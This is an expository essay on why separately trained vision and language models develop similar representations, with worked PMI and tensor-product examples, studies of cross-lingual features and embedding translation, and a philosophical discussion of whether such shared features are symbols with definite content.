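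Qwen3-VL had learned from pictures paired with text, so Murphy and Brostow repeated the test with 19 image classifiers that had never received text. A language model's rotated direction raised the odds of the intended category about twentyfold. On a logarithmic scale, this was 23 per cent of the effect of the classifier's own direction. In the reverse test, a classifier's direction had 20 per cent of the effect of the language model's own. About two thirds of the effect on classifiers extended to closely related categories, so a push towards one breed of dog would also favour other breeds. This fits well with the models matching most closely on broad distinctions.

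The classifiers are not entirely free of language, however, because people chose their 1,000 categories and each category has a name. DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learned without labels, arrange items much as language models do, but their directions did not line up with those of language models. Murphy and Brostow take this to mean that a model must learn to produce meaningful outputs, such as words or categories, before its directions line up with a language model's. Another possibility is that the labels themselves supplied part of the match.

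### Similar structure and a single code

Even a perfect alignment score would not show that two models use the same code. The measures compare relations within each model, so every input could have the same nearest neighbours in both models even if a dog produces completely different activity in each. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) gives conditions under which separately trained models would provably be the same up to a rotation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that a match in structure doesn't settle what either model's activity is about, and *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers don't agree on what the models should converge to.

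Although the match is only partial, vision and language models share neighbours more often than expected by chance, so their representations keep some of the structure of what they stand for. As with Binder's pear and pineapple, arbitrary codes would give no reason to expect a lighthouse to be near a church tower in one network, let alone in two separate ones. The shared neighbours are therefore evidence against arbitrary symbols in the activity that researchers have measured, though a network could still have such symbols in some part of its activity that barely affects these scores.

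Grounded cognition and the shared-statistics reading both predict the much closer match between models of the same modality. The match suggests that the detail in a representation depends on the kind of input it came from, which fits grounded cognition. It also fits the shared-statistics reading, because photographs and captions share large regularities, such as the difference between animals and buildings, but a car's pose affects its photograph far more than its caption. A modality-free code that covered only those large regularities would be compatible with the evidence, but too coarse to tell the Golden Gate Bridge from other suspension bridges.

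## How shared statistics produce shared representations

A vision model and a language model can both give lighthouses and church towers similar representations, even if the models were trained separately. According to the shared-statistics reading, this happens because both sets of training data record the same world, in which some things occur together more often than others. This is a causal claim that researchers can derive step by step and test.

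### From co-occurrence to similarity

Huh and colleagues derive the claim for an idealised world made up of a sequence of separate events. Each modality records every event by a fixed one-to-one rule. For example, each kind of event has its own photograph and its own sentence, so anyone who knew the rules could work out the event from either one.

A learner receives pairs of records from one modality. In half the pairs, the two records come from moments close together in time, and in the other half they are picked independently. The learner has to distinguish the two kinds of pair. This is a contrastive task like CLIP's, except that both records in a pair come from the same modality.

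Let $P(a,b)$ be the probability that a pair from nearby moments consists of $a$ and $b$, and let $P(a)$ and $P(b)$ be how common each record is overall. An independent pair consists of $a$ and $b$ with probability $P(a)P(b)$. The best estimate of the odds that the pair came from nearby moments is the ratio of the two probabilities, and the logarithm of this ratio is the *pointwise mutual information* (PMI):

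$$\text{PMI}(a,b) = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

PMI is zero if two records occur together as often as they would by chance, positive if more often, and negative if less often.

The learner represents each record as a list of numbers, $f(a)$, and bases its estimate on the dot product of two lists, which is large when they point the same way. If the world is regular enough and the learner has enough data, training leads to

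$$f(a) \cdot f(b) = \text{PMI}(a,b) + c$$

where $c$ is the same for all pairs. Similarity inside the learner then equals PMI, apart from the constant.

Since each event has one photograph and one sentence, the photographs of two events occur together exactly as often as the sentences about them. Both modalities therefore have the same PMI for every pair of events, and a learner trained on photographs learns the same table of similarities as one trained on sentences. The two learners' vectors can still differ, because rotating all the vectors together leaves every dot product unchanged.

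### A world with four events

Suppose the world contains four kinds of event, which involve a boat, a harbour, a cow or a tractor, and each makes up a quarter of the total. These are invented probabilities for pairs of events that happen close together:

| | Boat | Harbour | Cow | Tractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Harbour | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Cow | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
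| Tractor | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

If pairs formed by chance, each would have a probability of 0.25 × 0.25, or 0.0625. Boat and harbour occur together 1.44 times as often as that, so their PMI is the natural logarithm of 1.44, or 0.36. For boat and cow, the ratio is 0.32 and the PMI is −1.14. For two boats, the PMI is 0.65. Both learners place boats near harbours and far from cows, and the distances are the same in both.

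Now suppose the writer uses one sentence, "We were by the sea", for both boats and harbours. This sentence makes up half the text, and it occurs near the cow sentence with a probability of 0.04, compared with 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 by chance. The ratio is again 0.32 and the PMI −1.14. The language learner still separates sea from farm exactly as the vision learner does, but it can't distinguish boats from harbours.

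The mapping can also fail in the other direction, when one event has several photographs. Suppose the camera shows boats from the front or from the side. If the view varies at random, the mapping still works, because front views and side views have the same PMI with everything, including each other, and the vision learner gives them the same list of numbers. But if photographers tend to stay in one place, two boat photographs taken close together might show the same view 90 per cent of the time. Two front views then have a PMI of 1.24, while a front view and a side view have a PMI of −0.96. The learner now places two views of a boat almost as far apart as a boat and a cow, and nothing in the text corresponds to this division.

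A car's pose has a similar effect in real vision models. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their proof strictly holds only for one-to-one records. Koepke and colleagues point out that text listing the value of every pixel would correspond one to one with a picture, but it would lose what makes language useful.

The proof also assumes that both modalities record the same events equally often, which is doubtful for the web. People photograph weddings far more than tax returns, but write about both. For next-token prediction, which is how most language models learn, Huh and colleagues rely on related results instead of the proof itself. They give three reasons why real networks might still converge. A network that has to do many tasks has fewer workable solutions, a larger network is more likely to reach the best one, and networks tend towards simple fits to their data. They also mention that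 networks might converge because researchers prefer systems that resemble people and so build similar ones.

### Perceptual structure in text

If the argument is right, text should contain some of the structure of what people see and hear. Max Louwerse, who explained the loud-blender experiment by links between words, holds a similar view, called *symbol interdependency*. On this view, words get their meaning partly from perception and partly from one another. People talk about the world they perceive, so the links between words come to reflect the links between things. Listeners can therefore often rely on the links between words, and need perception mainly for detail.

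Colour is a good test because psychologists have mapped how similar colours look to people. Abdou and colleagues found in 2021 that language models trained on text arrange colour words much as people perceive the colours, and that larger models come closer to the human arrangement. Huh and colleagues reproduced the result, then repeated the test with images. They counted which colours occur together in a collection of small photographs, calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) and derived a layout from it. The layouts from photographs and from text both roughly matched the perceptual one.

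This result illustrates the idealised argument with real data, but colour is a favourable case because a few dimensions are enough to describe how colours relate, and both photographs and sentences contain plenty of information about those relations. The match also covers only relations between colours. A model could learn from text that orange lies between red and yellow without having any state that resembles seeing orange.

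### Matching concepts by their relations

The shared-statistics reading implies that if two systems have the same table of similarities, it should be possible to match the items in one to the items in the other without any example pairs. For example, a bilingual speaker could rate how similar cat, dog, lion, shark and tortoise are to one another, then do the same for *Katze*, *Hund*, *Löwe*, *Hai* and *Schildkröte*. A program that received only the two sets of ratings could then match each English word to its German translation.

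Goldstone and Rogosky (2002), in *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*, built such a program to answer Fodor's argument that if a concept's meaning depends on its relations to a person's other concepts, then two people who differ in any of their beliefs can't share a concept. Fodor also argued that calling their concepts merely similar doesn't help, because measuring similarity requires some beliefs that are exactly the same. The program needs no shared beliefs. It begins with a weak link between every item in one system and every item in the other. A link grows stronger if its two items are at similar distances from other items that are also becoming linked, and weaker if either item has strong links elsewhere.

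The researchers tested the program on randomly placed points and a slightly displaced copy of them. With a displacement of 0.3 per cent of the range, it matched all the points in fewer than half of the trials with three points, in 74 per cent with five, and in 92 per cent with fifteen. Larger systems have far more possible wrong matches, but each point also has more relations that distinguish it from the others. When the researchers favoured one correct pair at the start, the program also matched the other pairs more accurately.

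The four-event world shows why small systems are hard to match. Swapping boat with harbour, or sea with farm, leaves the table of probabilities unchanged. Eight of the 24 possible ways to match photographs with sentences fit the table perfectly, so no program could tell which of them is right.

These tests used tiny displacements and points that didn't represent real concepts. Roads and Love (2019), in *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, used real data. They derived separate systems of concepts from the co-occurrence of words in web text, of labels on about nine million pictures, and of labels on about two million sound clips. For any proposed matching of concepts between two systems, they calculated how well the systems' tables of similarities agreed, and tested whether more accurate matchings scored higher.

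With all the concepts that text and pictures had in common, the correlation between accuracy and score was 0.99. It depended heavily on the number of concepts:

| Concepts | Correlation between accuracy and score |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.96 |
| 300 | 0.98 |

Confusing two members of the same group, such as two fruits, also lowered the score less on average (0.16 per cent) than confusing members of different groups, such as a fruit and a musical instrument (1.31 per cent).

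These results show that the information needed for matching exists, but not that a learner could find it. Roads and Love knew the right answer and sampled matchings of known accuracy. A learner would have to search, and even ten concepts allow about 3.6 million matchings. Some wrong matchings also scored higher than the right one. In addition, the picture system came from labels, words that people or programs had chosen, so some of its agreement with text may come from language. The researchers partly addressed this by testing a network that had learned from pixels without labels, and its agreement with text was still fairly high.

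### Translating between embedding spaces

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced vec2vec, a method for translating between the embeddings of different text encoders. It takes a million embeddings from each of two encoders, with different passages for each encoder, and trains networks to convert each encoder's embeddings into the other's. The converted embeddings must be hard to tell from real ones, match the originals when converted back, and keep their similarities to one another.

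The researchers then converted the embedding of a new passage and checked whether the nearest of 8,192 embeddings from the other encoder belonged to the same passage. Across 20 directions of conversion among five encoders, it did so 82 to 100 per cent of the time. Six of these were easy because the two encoders were built on the same earlier model, and their embeddings matched at least 99 per cent of the time without conversion. In the other 14, unconverted embeddings almost never matched, so nearly all the success there came from the conversion.

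Translation between the encoders' embeddings depends on text similar to the training passages, which came from questions and Wikipedia answers. On medical records, accuracy in the 14 harder translations ranged from 1 to 60 per cent. In one test, accuracy was still 81 per cent when one encoder's share of the training data was cut from a million embeddings to 50,000, but fell to 1 per cent at 10,000. Training was also unstable, so the researchers ran it several times and kept the best result. The tests with CLIP used its embeddings of text, so they don't show translation between text and pictures. Results in those tests ranged from 0 to 72 per cent, and the researchers present them as a promising sign for other modalities.

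*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) is a simpler method that does as well or better with 60,000 embeddings instead of two million. It sorts each encoder's embeddings into clusters, matches clusters across encoders by how similar each is to the others from its own encoder, and fits a linear map that is close to a rotation. This fits the idealised argument well, since that argument allows the two encoders' representations to differ only by a rotation.

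Pictures and text are harder to match without pairs. Koepke and colleagues object that successes come from restricted settings, such as collections with only 100 categories. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, answered part of this objection with seven vision models, three language models and four collections of captioned photographs. Like Dar, they matched clusters first, since vision and language models agree mainly on broad groups, and then refined a single rotation. They used separate sets of pictures and captions with no pairs in common.

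They scored the result by the share of captions that lay closer to a picture than its own caption did. A random match would score 0.5 and a perfect one 0. Their method averaged 0.154 on one standard collection, while Dar's scored 0.223 and vec2vec was usually close to random. CLIP, which did learn from paired pictures and captions, scores 0.0006. With 1,000 captions, their method would therefore place about 150 ahead of the right one on average, while CLIP would place fewer than one. The rotation still sorted photographs into ten categories with 47 per cent accuracy, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

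As the shared-statistics reading predicts, encoders that process the same kind of text match almost exactly, while pictures and text match only in broad structure. Such a match is no evidence of what either system refers to, as Goldstone and Rogosky stress about their own program. A match can show that one person's concept of a mushroom corresponds to another's without establishing that either concept has anything to do with mushrooms.

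### Changing the training data

Correspondence between trained models is indirect evidence about why shared features form. A more direct test is to change the training data and see whether those features still form. Multilingual models suit this test because researchers can easily vary the mixture of languages.

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up between 20 and 90 per cent of the text, and the other languages shared the rest equally. The researchers then scored how evenly each feature's activity was spread over the five languages:

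$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l \log p_l$$

Here $p_l$ is the share of the feature's active sequences in language $l$. A feature active in only one language scores 0, one equally active in two scores 0.43, and one equally active in all five scores 1.

In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the end, whatever the share of English. A model trained on equal amounts of the other four languages and no English showed the same pattern. Shared features therefore don't require English, or any dominant language, as an intermediary. Training without English tests this better than applying the logit lens to a finished model, because it removes the supposed cause.

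Harrasse and colleagues go further and call the shared space a property of the architecture. Their experiments don't establish this, because every model learned from several languages that describe much the same world, so shared statistics were always present as a possible cause. In the smaller, four-layer models they trained, the scores were similar at every layer. They suggest that the pattern needs a certain depth, but those models also learned from different text, a set of simple stories translated into all five languages.

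### Shared neurons and limited capacity

A network might share features because it lacks room to store everything separately. Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, looked for signs of this in training checkpoints of the multilingual model BLOOM and in a smaller 16-language model of their own.

After 1,000 steps of BLOOM's training, linear probes could easily identify the language of a text from the model's activity at every layer. After 400,000 steps, this was much harder in the early and middle layers but still easy near the output, where the model has to choose words in a particular language.

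The researchers then took 200 concepts, such as a house or an earthquake, and measured how well each neuron's activity predicted whether a sentence contained the concept. Early in training, the neurons that predicted a concept well differed between languages, but they overlapped more as training went on. Late in training, activating neurons identified from Spanish sentences made the model write sensible English about the concept. These neurons therefore seem to represent the concept independently of the language. However, the test sentences in other languages were machine-translated from English, which may have made the languages look more alike than they are.

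Separate codes formed first and merged later, which fits compression. This doesn't show that limited capacity caused the merging, because the researchers didn't vary capacity while keeping everything else fixed. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features between languages than a smaller model did, the opposite of what we would expect if limited capacity were the main cause. However, Riemenschneider and Frank cite earlier work in which models with too many parameters for their data were worse at connecting languages. A bias toward simple solutions might explain both findings, since a single code for "house" is simpler than 16, even for a network with room for all of them.

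### The role of translated text

Web text contains translations, dictionaries and pages that mix languages. A model could use these as paired examples, much as CLIP uses captions. Goldstone and Rogosky's work suggests it might need only a few. If shared features depended on such text, they would come from explicit links between languages rather than from similar patterns of use.

Neither training study distinguishes between the possibilities, because neither compared training on text with translations to training on text without them. A decisive experiment would train one model on ordinary multilingual text and another on the same amount of text with all translations and mixed-language pages removed.

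Older work on word embeddings suggests that the second model would still develop some shared features. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a method that matches word embeddings from separately trained systems without a dictionary, even for languages as different as English and Finnish. It also describes similar work on speech and text. Matching without paired examples was less accurate than matching with them, but still fairly robust. However, Jha and colleagues note that such methods typically benefit from vocabulary the languages share, which acts as a small set of pairs. Similarities in how words are used may therefore be enough for a rough match, which translations and shared words then make precise.

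### Whether it is "only" statistics

A feature caused by shared statistics can still be an abstraction. In the four-event world, when the view of a boat varied at random, the learner gave front and side views the same representation. It ignored the view because the view predicted nothing, and leaving out detail in this way is abstraction in the ordinary sense.

Human concepts may have similar causes. On Barsalou's theory, a child's concept of a dog develops from sights, sounds and feelings that occurred together. Some human concept cells that respond to one person also start to respond to another after the two have appeared together. Roads and Love suggest that children might learn some words by matching whole systems of concepts. They found that the words children learn first are easier to match between text and pictures than random words are, especially in small sets. Children may learn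 those words first because parents use them most, so this is weak evidence about how children learn. But if a network's representations didn't count as concepts because they were learned from co-occurrence, it would be hard to explain why many human concepts should count.

Someone who defends the word "only" needs to name something that human concepts have and a network's features lack. One candidate is independence from the regularities that produced them. When photographers stayed put, the learner in the example split one boat into two because nothing in the photographs connected the two views. A child who walks around a boat learns that both views belong to it, and will recognise the boat in a field of cows. If a network's boat feature failed to respond to a boat in that field, or responded to harbours with no boats in them, it would be fair to say that the feature tracks the usual surroundings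 of boats more than it tracks boats. Independence in this sense depends on how well a feature generalises, which could differ from one feature to the next.

### A common pattern or one representation

The argument from co-occurrence predicts matching patterns, but not that anything uses them as one representation. The rotation that Schnaus and colleagues fitted connects two networks that have no access to each other, and only the researchers benefit from it. A single network could contain the same situation, with one arrangement of concepts for pictures and a similar one for text that never affect each other. Several experiments would give different results in the two cases:

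| Experiment | Two matching patterns | One representation in use |
|---|---|---|
| Insert activity from text while the network processes a picture | Works only after a researcher fits a translation | Works unchanged, at normal strength |
| Remove the activity | Impairs one kind of input | Impairs both to a similar degree |
| Teach a new fact through text alone | The fact is missing when the question comes as a picture | The fact is available from the picture |
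| Change what occurs with what in new training pictures only | The arrangement for text stays as it was | The arrangement for text changes too |

Representations of simple words pass the first test across languages, since a model can translate a concept from activity averaged over other languages. For pictures and text, the results within a single network are mixed. Facts that a model learns in one language often fail to transfer to another, so a shared code for words doesn't guarantee shared knowledge. The last experiment comes closest to testing the cause directly. If a model were trained on new photographs of boats among cows and then also treated the words "boat" and "cow" as more closely related, the pictures would have changed something the model uses to process text.

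No single row is decisive, because a network could keep separate codes for pictures and text and learn a reliable translation between them. It would then behave, for most purposes, as if it had one representation, and a new fact might transfer even though inserted activity had no effect.

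## Whether a shared feature is a symbol

If a network used the same representation for the Golden Gate Bridge in photographs and in sentences, that representation would be modality-general, but it might not be a symbol. In *The Best Game in Town*, Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum mention the psychologist Susan Carey's theory that people track objects with representations that are amodal but picture-like. They also point out that a single sense could have its own language-like code.

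A feature that responds to several kinds of input is therefore an amodal symbol only if it also has the right kind of structure and stands for something in particular, such as the Golden Gate Bridge rather than San Francisco landmarks in general.

### Six properties of a language of thought

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues defend the language of thought with evidence from perception, infants, animals and unreflective adult thinking. They describe it by six properties:

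| Property | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete constituents | Separate parts stand for a thing and for each of its properties | Deleting "pink" from "pink square" leaves "square" intact |
| Role-filler independence | An item is the same in every role, and a role is the same whatever fills it | "John" in "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" |
| Predicate-argument structure | Applying a property to a thing gives something true or false | "Mary is tall" |
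| Logical operators | Separate symbols stand for NOT, AND, OR and IF | "A or B" and "not A" lead to "B" |
| Inferential promiscuity | Reasoning can use the representation automatically, without help from spoken language | Drawing a conclusion without putting it into words |
| Abstract content | The representation covers a category without its details | BOTTLE, with no particular shape or colour |

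They allow that a format can be more or less language-like on each of these properties, and that a language of thought might lack some of them. But they predict that the properties cluster, so finding some in a system should make the others more likely.

One of their main examples is the *object file*, the visual system's record of an object it is tracking. People can forget an object's colour and still remember its orientation, which suggests that the object file stores the two as separate constituents. People also sometimes attribute a feature of one object to another. This could hardly happen unless the feature kept its identity independently of both objects, so these errors are evidence of role-filler independence. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues know of no research on logical operators in object files, so the evidence is incomplete even for this example.

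### Testing the features against the list

The findings about networks bear mainly on abstract content and discrete constituents. Abstract content has the best support, because a feature that responds to photographs and to seven languages must leave out much of their detail. However, a feature that responds to a wide range of inputs doesn't necessarily represent a single category. For example, one CLIP unit responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip.

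The antonym edits to Claude 3.5 Haiku changed the operation, the operand and the language separately, which is good evidence of discrete constituents. A sparse autoencoder's output is weaker evidence, because the method describes all activity as a sum of separate features, whether or not the network treats them as separate.

Role-filler independence is harder to assess because most tests of shared features involve a single subject, such as a bridge or a book, that has no role relative to anything else. A better test would use pictures of a dog chasing a cat and a cat chasing a dog, along with the matching sentences. If the network represents roles and fillers independently, the same dog feature should be active in all four, and separate activity should indicate which animal is chasing, in both pictures and text.

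Murphy and Brostow came closest to this when they changed the dog in one half of an image but not the dog in the other half. But their edit relied on the positions of the image patches, which is closer to how a map works. Moving a marker on a map also changes what the marker represents, so Quilty-Dunn and colleagues deny that maps have full role-filler independence.

Tests with new combinations of words give mixed results. Millière and Buckner report that standard transformers are almost perfect at using familiar words in familiar structures, even when the combinations are missing from their training data. The same models failed almost completely when they had to build new structures, such as more deeply nested phrases. Later work traced some of these failures to accidental patterns in the tests, and the models improved significantly once researchers removed them. These tests used only text,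 so they don't show whether a feature shared between text and pictures combines equally well.

A feature for the bridge is at most one part of a thought. To represent that the bridge is red, a network has to combine the bridge feature with a feature for red into something that can be true or false. Having both features active isn't enough, since they would also be active for a sentence about a red car on the bridge. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues set a stricter test, which is to distinguish "That spherical object is red" from "That red object is spherical". The studies of shared features don't test for this kind of structure.

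Studies of shared features also provide almost no evidence about logical operators. Claude's features for opposites differ from a NOT operator because the opposite of "small" is "large", while "not small" also includes medium-sized things. Pictures are a poor place to look for negation because they don't single out any particular absence. A photograph of an empty room shows no dog, but it also shows no piano.

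The evidence on inferential promiscuity is partly negative, because models often fail to use in one language what they have learned in another. Researchers can sometimes correct an answer by strengthening the right neurons, but Quilty-Dunn and colleagues require the representation to be available for reasoning automatically, without such intervention.

*Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?* (Lupyan, 2023) argues that discrete constituents, role-filler independence and logical operators all fit human cognition poorly. If this is right, a network's concepts could be much like ours without being symbols in a language of thought.

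### Arbitrary signs and meaningful distances

Barsalou's definition of an amodal symbol includes arbitrariness, which isn't among the six properties. Features in a network are not fully arbitrary, because they lie in a space where features with similar meanings are close together. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues list vectors in such a space as a different format from a language of thought.

Postcodes show that a set of signs can be only partly arbitrary. A postcode looks nothing like the street it stands for, and the post office could have chosen different letters, but similar codes generally stand for places near each other. Likewise, the direction a network uses for the bridge is arbitrary, but its distances from the network's other directions are not.

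This makes features unlike symbols only if the network uses the distances. Similarly, a sorting office uses the pattern in postcodes if it sends a letter with an unlisted code to the area with the most similar codes, but not if it just looks up every code in a list.

Networks seem to represent related categories close together, since pushing an image classifier towards one category also favoured related ones in Murphy and Brostow's tests. In a classical symbol system, an operation on SPANIEL affects TERRIER only if a rule connects the two. The distances between categories therefore count against the strict, arbitrary kind of symbol, but they don't rule out the six properties that Quilty-Dunn and colleagues describe, because none of those requires neighbouring symbols to be unrelated.

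### Symbols made of vectors

A defender of symbols can also reply that vectors might be what a network's symbols consist of, much as a computer's symbols consist of voltages. One well-known scheme, the *tensor product*, combines each item with a vector for its role:

$$S = \text{john} \otimes \text{agent} + \text{mary} \otimes \text{patient}$$

The sign $\otimes$ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other, which gives a table. Suppose that john is (3, 1), mary is (2, 5), agent is (0.6, 0.8) and patient is (−0.8, 0.6). The sum for "John loves Mary" is then

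$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 3.6 \\ -3.4 & 3.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

Neither the vector for john nor the vector for mary appears in this table. But multiplying the table by the agent vector gives 0.2 × 0.6 + 3.6 × 0.8 = 3 for the first row and −3.4 × 0.6 + 3.8 × 0.8 = 1 for the second, which is the vector for john. Multiplying the table by the patient vector gives the vector for mary.

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues object that such schemes only simulate composition, because the original elements don't keep their identity in the result. That is true of the table, but a later layer could easily do the multiplication and recover John. Whether John then counts as a constituent depends partly on whether a constituent must be present as a part or need only be available for use.

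Language models seem to have a simpler scheme that is less open to the objection. Millière and Buckner describe research that found "binding ID" vectors, which a model adds to its representations of things that belong together. For "Ann lives in Paris and Ben lives in Rome", this would give

$$\text{Ann} + b_1, \quad \text{Paris} + b_1, \quad \text{Ben} + b_2, \quad \text{Rome} + b_2$$

Here "Paris" keeps its own vector, and the shared $b_1$ links it to Ann. If the model works this way, swapping $b_1$ and $b_2$ on the two cities should make it answer that Ann lives in Rome. A similar test with a photograph of Ann and a typed sentence about Paris would show whether the same links work across modalities.

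In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn posed a dilemma for neural networks, which Millière and Buckner say is still unresolved. Either networks can't explain why anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" also understands "Paul loves Jerry", or they can explain it but merely implement a classical symbol system. Merely implementing a symbol system would count against networks as a new theory of thought, but much less against the claim that they contain symbols, because a network that implements a symbol system contains them.

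### Many routes to one state

To be a symbol, even a feature with all the right structure would need a definite content, something that it is about. Responding to many kinds of input might seem to help determine that content. If photographs of a bridge and English and Japanese sentences about it all activate a feature, the bridge is the obvious thing that connects them.

The philosopher Fred Dretske made a similar argument in 1981, which the blog post *Hearing eardrums, a problem for informational semantics?* quotes at length. When a doorbell rings, your eardrum vibrates, and the vibration causes a state in your brain. Dretske asked why this state is about the bell and not your eardrum. Part of his answer was that very different patterns at the eye or ear can cause the same perceptual state, so the state carries information about the object that produced them all rather than about any one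 pattern.

Dretske thought that voltmeters don't believe anything because a voltmeter's reading, unlike a person's belief, carries information about how it was produced. A voltage can move the pointer by only one route, through a current, a magnetic field and a twisting force, so the pointer's position carries information about each of these steps as well as the voltage. A person can come to believe that Elmer has died by reading it, hearing it or seeing it happen, and the belief doesn't indicate which.

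Dretske's *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983) extends the idea to concepts. A child sees birds in many colours, positions and activities, and learns to turn all these experiences into one internal state that carries the information that something is a bird. The inputs may share no physical property, only this information. Dretske holds that discarding the rest of the information is the essence of forming a concept.

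The comparison with beliefs is one of the strongest arguments for the view that the bridge feature is an amodal symbol. It explains why it matters that routes as different as pixels and Japanese characters can activate the same feature, and it treats the loss of sensory detail as what makes a state conceptual. But human concept cells and many shared representations in networks keep some trace of the route that activated them, which is some evidence against the comparison.

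In *Lloyd's Dialectical Theory of Representation*, Aizawa (1994) argues that having multiple channels of information is neither sufficient nor necessary for a state to represent something. Dan Lloyd's theory makes multiple channels one of three conditions that are together sufficient. Aizawa describes an arrangement of dominoes that meets all three. One domino knocks over two others, which together knock over a fourth, and the fourth starts a chain that could switch on a motor. The fall of the fourth domino carries information about the first, but nobody would say that it means anything. Multiple channels are also unnecessary, because a person who hears with only one ear can still think about a trumpet solo.

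Lloyd's theory also requires at least two channels to be active for the state to occur, which makes false alarms rarer. A photograph or a sentence alone can activate the bridge feature, so it has more ways to activate by mistake.

### The disjunction problem

The philosopher Dan Ryder objects, in comments on the blog post, that Dretske's argument rules out any single pattern at the eye or ear as the content of a state, but not a long list of patterns joined by "or". If the list includes every pattern that activates the state, the state tracks the list at least as reliably as it tracks the bell. Ryder adds that we can't simply forbid contents with "or" in them, because some concepts have such contents. Jade, for example, is either of two minerals, jadeite or nephrite.

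In 1986 Dretske replied that people gain and lose ways of recognising a thing as they learn, so only the thing itself stays constant. Ryder answers that learning sometimes changes what a concept is about, and that the longest list of those ways stays constant too. Dretske's reply is even less useful for a network that has finished training, because its weights are fixed and the list of inputs that activate a feature is therefore fixed too.

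A hypothetical example shows how hard it is to exclude such lists. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 inputs concern the Golden Gate Bridge, and 90 of these activate the feature. Another 200 concern other San Francisco landmarks, and 20 of these activate it. None of the other 700 inputs activate it.

| Possible content | Probability of the content, given the feature | Probability of the feature, given the content |
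|---|---|---|
| The bridge | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| The bridge or another landmark | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Any input pattern that activates the feature | 1.00 | 1.00 |

One possible rule assigns a feature the content that is most probable when the feature is active. This rule ranks "the bridge or another landmark" above "the bridge", so activating for any landmark would count as correct. Another possible rule assigns the content that makes the feature most likely to be active. It correctly ranks "the bridge" above the longer description, but it ranks the list of input patterns above both.

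Roche and Sober's *Disjunction and Distality* treats these as separate problems. The *disjunction problem* is to explain why a state is about dogs rather than about dogs or distant foxes. The *distality problem* is to explain why it is about dogs rather than about patterns on the retina. The paper examines eight theories that rely only on probabilities like those in the table, and 240 combinations of them. Some solve one problem and some solve the other, but none solves both. Researchers often name a feature after the inputs that activate it most. This result suggests that activation statistics can't show what the feature is about, however many inputs they cover.

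Fodor, who named the disjunction problem, proposed that a state is about the cause on which its other causes depend. Distant foxes activate a person's dog state only because dogs do, but dogs would activate it even if foxes did not, so the state is about dogs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains that this solution has trouble when a state can be activated through several senses. If a dog's appearance no longer activated the state, its bark still would, so no single link underlies all the others. Fodor's solution has the same problem with the bridge feature, which both photographs and text activate, even though this variety of routes supports Dretske's argument.

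In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Gilad Landau and Aviv Keren apply the disjunction problem to the convergence of separately trained models. Two models would have the same alignment score whether their states represented dogs alone or also foxes in poor light, so their agreement can't settle what either represents. The same objection applies to a single feature that responds to both pictures and text.

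Landau and Keren suggest looking at what a state does. According to *teleosemantic* theories, a state is about whatever it has the function of tracking. In classical versions, evolution gives the state that function. The philosopher Nicholas Shea allows learning to do so too, which would let a network's states have functions. Millière and Buckner give the example of a state in a frog's brain that responds to flies and sometimes to bees. If its function is to detect flies, responding to a bee is a mistake.

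This approach makes CLIP's "iPod" error harder to classify. Printed words helped CLIP find the right captions in training, so a unit may have the function of tracking either iPods or their written name. Its content would then be "an iPod or the word 'iPod'".

Millière and Buckner describe a way to check whether a particular mistake comes from a false representation. If a model gives a singular subject a plural verb, researchers can test whether the model's internal activity marks the subject as plural, then change the activity to singular and see whether the verb becomes correct. A similar test could use a photograph of Lisbon's red suspension bridge, which looks a lot like the Golden Gate. If the model called it the Golden Gate, researchers could suppress the Golden Gate feature and see whether the model then gave the right answer. A correction would be evidence that the feature had misrepresented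 the bridge, but that interpretation would still depend on a theory of what the feature is supposed to track.

### Newman's objection

The arrangement of features might be a better guide to what they represent than the inputs that activate each one. A vision model and a language model both place their representations of lighthouses near those of church towers, and perhaps this arrangement connects the representations to the actual objects. Bertrand Russell had a similar idea, that we learn only about the structure of the world from science, and the mathematician Max Newman objected to it in 1928.

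Suppose a network has a set of states $V$ and a relation $E$ that holds between states that are near each other. Now take any set of things $W$ with the same number of members, and pair them off with the states in any way you like. If $g$ is the pairing, define a relation among the things by

$$R = \{(g(a), g(b)) : (a, b) \in E\}$$

$R$ has the same structure as $E$, whatever the things are. For example, suppose the states for lighthouse and church tower are near each other and the state for pizza is far from both. You could pair the three states with a teapot, the Moon and last Tuesday, respectively, and define a relation that holds only between the teapot and the Moon. The claim that some relation in the world matches the network's structure therefore implies only that the world contains enough things.

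Li, Karamolegkou and colleagues (2023), in *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements*, raise this objection about their own results. They compared language models' representations of words with brain activity recorded while people read or listened to stories. They fitted a rotation between the two on 950 examples and tested it on other words. In the best cases, the right word was among the ten nearest about a quarter of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent by chance.

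A match like this isn't trivial in Newman's sense, because the researchers measured the second set of relations instead of inventing it, so the test could have failed. The same is true of alignment scores between vision and language models. But even a nontrivial match between two structures doesn't make one a representation of the other. For example, the brain activity matches the language model as well as the model matches the brain activity, but neither is about the other.

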